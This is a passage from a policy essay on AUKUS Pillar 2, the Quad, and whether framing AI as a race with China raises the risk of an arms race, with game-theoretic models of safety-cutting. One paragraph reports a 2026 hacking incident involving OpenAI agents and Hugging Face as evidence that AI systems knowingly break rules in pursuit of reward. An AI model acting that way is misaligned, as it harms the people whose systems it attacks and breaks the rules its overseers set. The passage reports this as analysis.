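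Easier trade doesn't by itself give a military anything new. Almost four years after AUKUS began, the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney called Pillar 2 "a solution in search of a problem". The governments had started from a list of attractive technologies rather than from military needs, and in 2022 they expanded the list from four areas to eight. Pillar 2 had little money of its own. Australia had an agency with more than 550 staff for the submarine programme, while the British defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar 2 team. The centre acknowledged that secrecy might hide some progress. It wanted a shared fund and one to three flagship projects, preferably using technology that was nearly ready.

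Abraham Denmark, who helped set up AUKUS in the Biden administration, and Charles Edel also called the priorities "too broad and unfocused" in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. They proposed concentrating on autonomy, long-range strike and missile defence. *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused* (2025), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, largely agreed but warned that narrowing the work too quickly could shut out Japan and South Korea, which have useful skills in some of these areas.

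Pillar 2's defenders accept most of the complaints about it but argue that it can still succeed. The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast* argued that it could still help the armed forces much sooner than the submarines would. The article blamed poor execution, saying that the three governments ran innovation contests together but assessed and funded companies separately, so one project could end up on three timetables. It proposed a visible budget, a named leader and a date for first use for each project, and payments that stop if the project misses its milestones.

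In May 2026 the three defence ministers finally chose a flagship project, which will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. In the Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), Britain's John Healey admitted that on AUKUS "we talked too much and delivered too little", and committed more than £150 million. Australia's Richard Marles said all three countries were putting in "real money", but neither he nor America's Pete Hegseth gave a figure for the project.

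Work has moved quickly since. Rafidiarimanda (2026) reported in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* that a British uncrewed submarine launched an inert American torpedo off Scotland in September. In October, Australia unveiled payloads for three of its own uncrewed vessels just before a joint exercise in San Diego. The governments were building on existing efforts. The partners had tested payloads in exercises over three years, and Australia was already planning to spend up to A$5.8 billion over a decade on uncrewed undersea warfare, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026).

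In ASPI's ranking, China had 56.9% of the high-impact research on autonomous underwater vehicles and all ten of the leading institutions, while AUKUS had 14.3% of the research. Yet a factory in New South Wales run by the American company Anduril is now delivering Ghost Shark undersea drones to the Australian Navy, so the partners' small share of the research evidently hasn't stopped them from building the vehicles. This doesn't show that their drones are better than China's, and the research gap could still matter for later generations of drones.

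### The Quad's return to summits

The Quad has a broader agenda than AUKUS and has had a more difficult few years. Its leaders didn't meet between September 2024 and November 2026. Dhruva Jaishankar, in *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, largely blames disputes between India and the US over tariffs and over President Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military leaders. India was due to host a summit, but Trump wouldn't travel there without a trade deal, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026).

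Officials kept working in the meantime, launching a critical minerals initiative in July 2025, and some working groups meet every month. But when the United States Studies Centre brought together 35 officials and experts from the four countries in February 2026, participants agreed that the Quad had struggled to deliver on many of its announcements. The centre's *Meeting the moment* (2026) records their complaint that the agenda had become "sprawling". The Quad has no permanent secretariat, and participants disagreed about whether one would help or make the group less flexible. Poor coordination has also left some countries in the region with four separate offers of the same English-language training.

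The Quad looks healthier at the end of 2026. Its foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 31 October, their third meeting of the year, and announced an AI accelerator, which the leaders endorsed in Manila on 17 November. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the accelerator is meant to coordinate and fund both access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific and help in deploying it, but the release gives no budget for it. The leaders also announced a forum for business leaders in early 2027 and closer work on cybersecurity.

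The accelerator is a form of technology cooperation, but it is meant to spread AI to other countries rather than support the joint research that Cave and her co-authors had in mind. That aim is closer to Jeffrey Ding's view of what makes a technology valuable. The accelerator could help trusted suppliers compete with China's cheap open-weight models in the region even if it adds nothing to the Quad's share of research papers.

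The four governments also remain careful about how they describe their purpose. Shalal (2026) reported in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* that the ministers in Atlanta condemned economic coercion through export restrictions but didn't name China. All four may be able to sign because the wording leaves China out. It would be harder to avoid naming China in a centre with "China technology" in its remit, which may be one reason to start with Five Eyes and Japan and invite India later.

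### Poor coordination or different interests

The 2023 proposals for shared grants, easier movement and an agreed division of work should help a lot if partners have fallen short mainly because of poor coordination. They will achieve much less if the partners want different things or can't legally share their work with each other.

AUKUS Pillar 2 is decent evidence for the coordination explanation. It drifted while it had eight priorities and no clear budget, then sped up after ministers chose one project and funded it. Some of that speed came from the technology already being well advanced, but choosing such a project is part of coordination.

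The Quad's long gap between summits is harder to explain this way. India and the US were arguing about tariffs and Pakistan, and research grants or technology visas would not have settled either dispute. The working groups survived, which suggests that technical cooperation can continue at a modest level when leaders fall out. The proposed division of work would require governments to entrust whole technologies to each other, which is less likely in those conditions.

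Secrecy limits what even close partners can share. Nicolas Groffman, general counsel of a defence firm, expects the new undersea project to create tiers of access. A few agencies and contractors in the three AUKUS countries would see the raw data, close partners such as Japan might receive selected products based on it, and a less close partner's coast guard might be told only that a ship is suspicious. Sharing more could reveal where a sensor is and how well it works. Australia's 2024 export-control reforms similarly made transfers easier within AUKUS and tightened the rules for most people outside it.

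This creates a problem for the aggregate lead. Combining research shares works best in a large group, which in machine learning would need at least six countries, but secrets are easier to keep in a small one. Governments can change the limits on sharing, and in May 2026 the AUKUS ministers agreed to shorten the list of technologies excluded from licence-free trade. But when companies asked the State Department to bring Canada into the AUKUS exemption, it refused because the law creating the exemption covers only Australia and the UK. Canada is already in Five Eyes, but it has an older exemption with different rules.

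The joint proposals therefore have the best chance in research that doesn't need to be classified. The United States Studies Centre recommends funding basic research with Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand to bring them into Pillar 2, provided that officials don't classify the projects too early. The grants and PhD exchanges that Cave and her co-authors propose would suit that work well, as would the open-source stage of their intelligence centre. Joint weapons projects would still depend on what each government is willing to show its partners.

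## Does the language of a race make an arms race more likely?

The 2023 report that Cave wrote with Gaida and other colleagues is subtitled "The global race for future power" and opens by warning that Western democracies are losing. Some researchers who study AI and international security worry that this kind of language could help start an arms race. Most of them are arguing with Washington and Silicon Valley rather than with Cave, but their objections also apply to parts of the programme she helped write.

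### The case for competing

Cave and her co-authors argue that if China keeps its lead, power could shift in the long term to an authoritarian state that develops and tests critical technologies out of sight of independent media and civil society. In the short term, they worry that China could combine its research lead with its efficient factories to gain "a stranglehold on the global supply" of some technologies. They say the Chinese Communist Party is willing to withhold supplies to punish governments and businesses. They accept that catching up will be expensive but think doing nothing could cost far more.

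The argument about supply is hard to fault. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need to make strong magnets, and a country with a second supplier has less to fear from such restrictions. But Chinese officials can make the same argument, because the US restricts China's access to advanced chips.

The argument about scrutiny is less straightforward in AI, where American companies also keep much of their work secret. Democracies still have a better chance of finding out when something goes wrong. After a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly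 break rules in pursuit of reward. American leadership in AI hadn't prevented the failure, though outsiders could examine it afterwards.

In 2021, Hanson and Cave also wrote of a "race to master" new technologies, but they gave more attention to how governments would manage them. They pointed out that regulation of social media had lagged about a decade behind its use. Ethical debate had also been slow, and the surveillance industry had meanwhile let its products support serious human rights abuses. Governments and technology companies were at odds, and no multilateral forum brought them together with civil society. They doubted that new technologies would arrive in a way that supported "ongoing international stability" unless governments dealt with these problems.

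They were partly worried about competition, because they thought bad relations with companies could leave democracies behind. Still, they treated rules and technical progress as one problem. The 2023 recommendations have four themes: investment and talent, global partnerships, intelligence, and moonshots (ambitious projects that are likely to fail but could bring huge benefits). Regulation isn't among them. That may only be because a report on research has a narrower scope, but a government that followed only the 2023 list would speed up its research and leave the problems raised in 2021 unsolved.

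### How racing can make AI less safe

Suppose democracies announce a large AI programme because they fear China. Officials in Beijing can't be sure what the programme is for, so they treat it as a threat and expand their own, which seems to confirm the democracies' fears. In this arms-race dynamic, each side speeds up because it expects the other to, and both end up less secure. Both are tempted to cut safety work because it takes time and people. They also become more secretive, which makes it harder for either to trust the other to keep an agreement.

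Rendall and colleagues apply this argument to AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They argue that a race could end with China ahead, cause a war, or leave humans unable to control the AI they built. Earlier arms races also carried the first two dangers, but losing control is new and would harm the winner as well as the loser.

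Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the pressure to cut safety, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

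A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

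*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

risk of disaster = 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when every team knows every team's capability. With *µ* set to 1, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
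| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The direction of the effects is informative, but the percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend heavily on *µ*, which sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Doubling *µ* to 2 would cut the risk for two bitter rivals from 50% to zero when nobody knows either side's capabilities.

The model partly supports Cave and her co-authors. If four democracies racing separately against China merged their efforts, the number of teams would fall from five to two, and the risk at full enmity would drop from 80% to 50%. The benefit would be smaller if the alliance made relations with China more hostile.

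The model's finding about information is more awkward for them, because they built the Tracker to show governments how far ahead their rivals are, and in the model this knowledge makes a disaster more likely. In practice, though, good information can also correct exaggerated fears. In the early 1960s, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet missile lead many Americans feared didn't exist. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that speeding up AGI could make the rivalry more stable by bringing clarity.

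The model also depends on the race having a finish line. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, competition in AI has no finish line, and knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. The Lowy Institute, where Cave once worked, has published similar doubts about the race metaphor. If rivals can catch up soon after losing, they have less reason to cut back on safety to be first.

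### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China didn't appear to be racing towards AGI. Its leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, and most of their influential advisers doubted that it was imminent. The government was instead promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, the kind of diffusion that Jeffrey Ding considers decisive. In a later book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". (Stephen Cave, who has written with Ó hÉigeartaigh about AI race rhetoric, is a different person from Danielle Cave.)

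Companies have found it useful to describe AI development as a race with China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

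There is less evidence that such talk changes what China does. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the US government published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one way race talk could do harm, but the evidence for it here is one person's account.

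The critics' own evidence also limits their case. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China didn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Either the talk influences Beijing less than the critics fear, or its effects are slow to appear. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, does promise in cautious terms to explore paths to general AI.

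Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose even if both countries wanted one. The usual reason for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of so powerful a system would be catastrophic, and even if control held, the few people in charge could overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning would be much worse than both sides holding back, and illustrate this with the following payoffs (the US first, then China):

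| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

They call this a trust dilemma, because each country wants to race only if it expects the other to. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the US's expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation.

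The low threshold depends on the payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the US would need to be more than 50% confident. If racing alone were worth more than joint restraint, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect the winner to keep control of superintelligence, and American democracy to survive it, will find the prisoner's dilemma more realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues, more optimistically, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

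Katzke and Futerman's argument is only about superintelligence. They say that the US can seek a general technological advantage without racing to build superintelligence, and most of what Cave and her co-authors propose is consistent with that. They also think that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail because military and civilian systems are too hard to tell apart, whereas a superintelligence project would stand out. The claim that such a project would stand out looks weaker now that companies sell their most capable models to ordinary customers and use them to speed up their own research.

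### Which recommendations could feed a race

Cave and her co-authors didn't start the competition. In 2017, six years before they published the Tracker, China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and it had begun building up its research long before that. They also have reason to doubt that China would match any restraint by democracies. Even in Katzke and Futerman's table, a country that holds back alone gets the worst result. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the US and China, although the two governments had reportedly been considering official talks on AI.

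Much of the programme has nothing to do with weapons. China is no less safe if Australia pays its PhD students a living wage or develops better vaccines. Beijing might dislike losing its hold on the battery market, but competing to make cheaper batteries doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Governments could justify all these measures without mentioning a race, and the measures would still be worth considering if China's research lead disappeared.

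Chinese officials have more reason to see other parts of the programme as hostile. The controls on experts are meant to deny China knowledge in sensitive fields, and AUKUS Pillar 2 develops AI and weapons for use against a capable opponent. The moonshot fund's effect would depend on what governments chose to pay for. If they spent it on frontier AI, the result could resemble the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024.

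The proposed intelligence centre on Chinese technology could ease or intensify a race. Its analysts could have checked a claim like Altman's before officials acted on it. But people who run a centre devoted to one rival have an incentive to keep finding threats. Governments could reduce that risk by publishing some of the centre's assessments, including those that find China weaker than expected. They could also make safety testing a condition of their grants for AI projects, which would return to the concerns that Hanson and Cave raised in 2021.

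### The dispute over ASPI's funding

Some Australians distrust ASPI's warnings because of who pays for them. Bob Carr, a former foreign minister, has accused ASPI of a one-sided, pro-American view of the world, and other critics link its position on China to money from the US State Department and arms manufacturers. The State Department's money for the 2023 report came from its Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda. Gaida and colleagues name one other funder, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Transformer lists Schmidt and his organisation among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China.

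ASPI says in the report that it remains "independent in the content of the research and in all editorial judgements". Even if that is true, funders can influence research without dictating its conclusions, by choosing researchers who already share their views. The funders are more likely to have influenced the choice of subject and the framing than the basic finding. Laurenceson and Sun, who oppose many of the policies ASPI favours, also find that China is far ahead of Australia in research. ASPI says it has charged for subscriptions to its data products since 2025, which may make the Tracker less dependent on sponsors.

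The funders' views are also less uniform than the objection implies. Schmidt co-wrote a 2025 paper warning that a race could push officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funded two of the institutions that Transformer connects to Biden's strategy of containing China. Knowing who funded research is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't reliably predict the conclusions.

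### China in the 2026 debate on slowing AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

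Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as unable to slow down alone. If Katzke and Futerman's reasoning also applies to companies, the problem may be easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because companies that would all prefer to slow down mainly need proof that their rivals are doing so. Tools for verifying a slowdown would help provide that proof.

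President Trump used China as an argument against restraint. In September, as calls for a slowdown grew, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the US would keep its lead over China. Rendall and colleagues see the same reasoning in his administration's wider opposition to AI regulation.

Amodei fears China's AI too, but he supports a slower pace. In January he compared AI chips for China to nuclear weapons for North Korea, yet eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were open to slowing down if Chinese companies agreed. A later paper from Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

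Jeffrey Ding disputes that paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He complains that people in the field have been saying since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and he doubts that armed forces could use a new AI system almost immediately. The rapid progress of 2026 has weakened his first objection. The second still matters, because a short lead is worth much less if armed forces take years to adopt new systems.

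A lead over China can also make it easier to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the US should race ahead partly so that it could later use some of its lead to work on safety. In January, Hassabis put Chinese companies about six months behind. If that estimate still holds and American companies tested each new model for three months before using it to help build the next one, two rounds of testing would use up their lead, unless Chinese companies waited as well.
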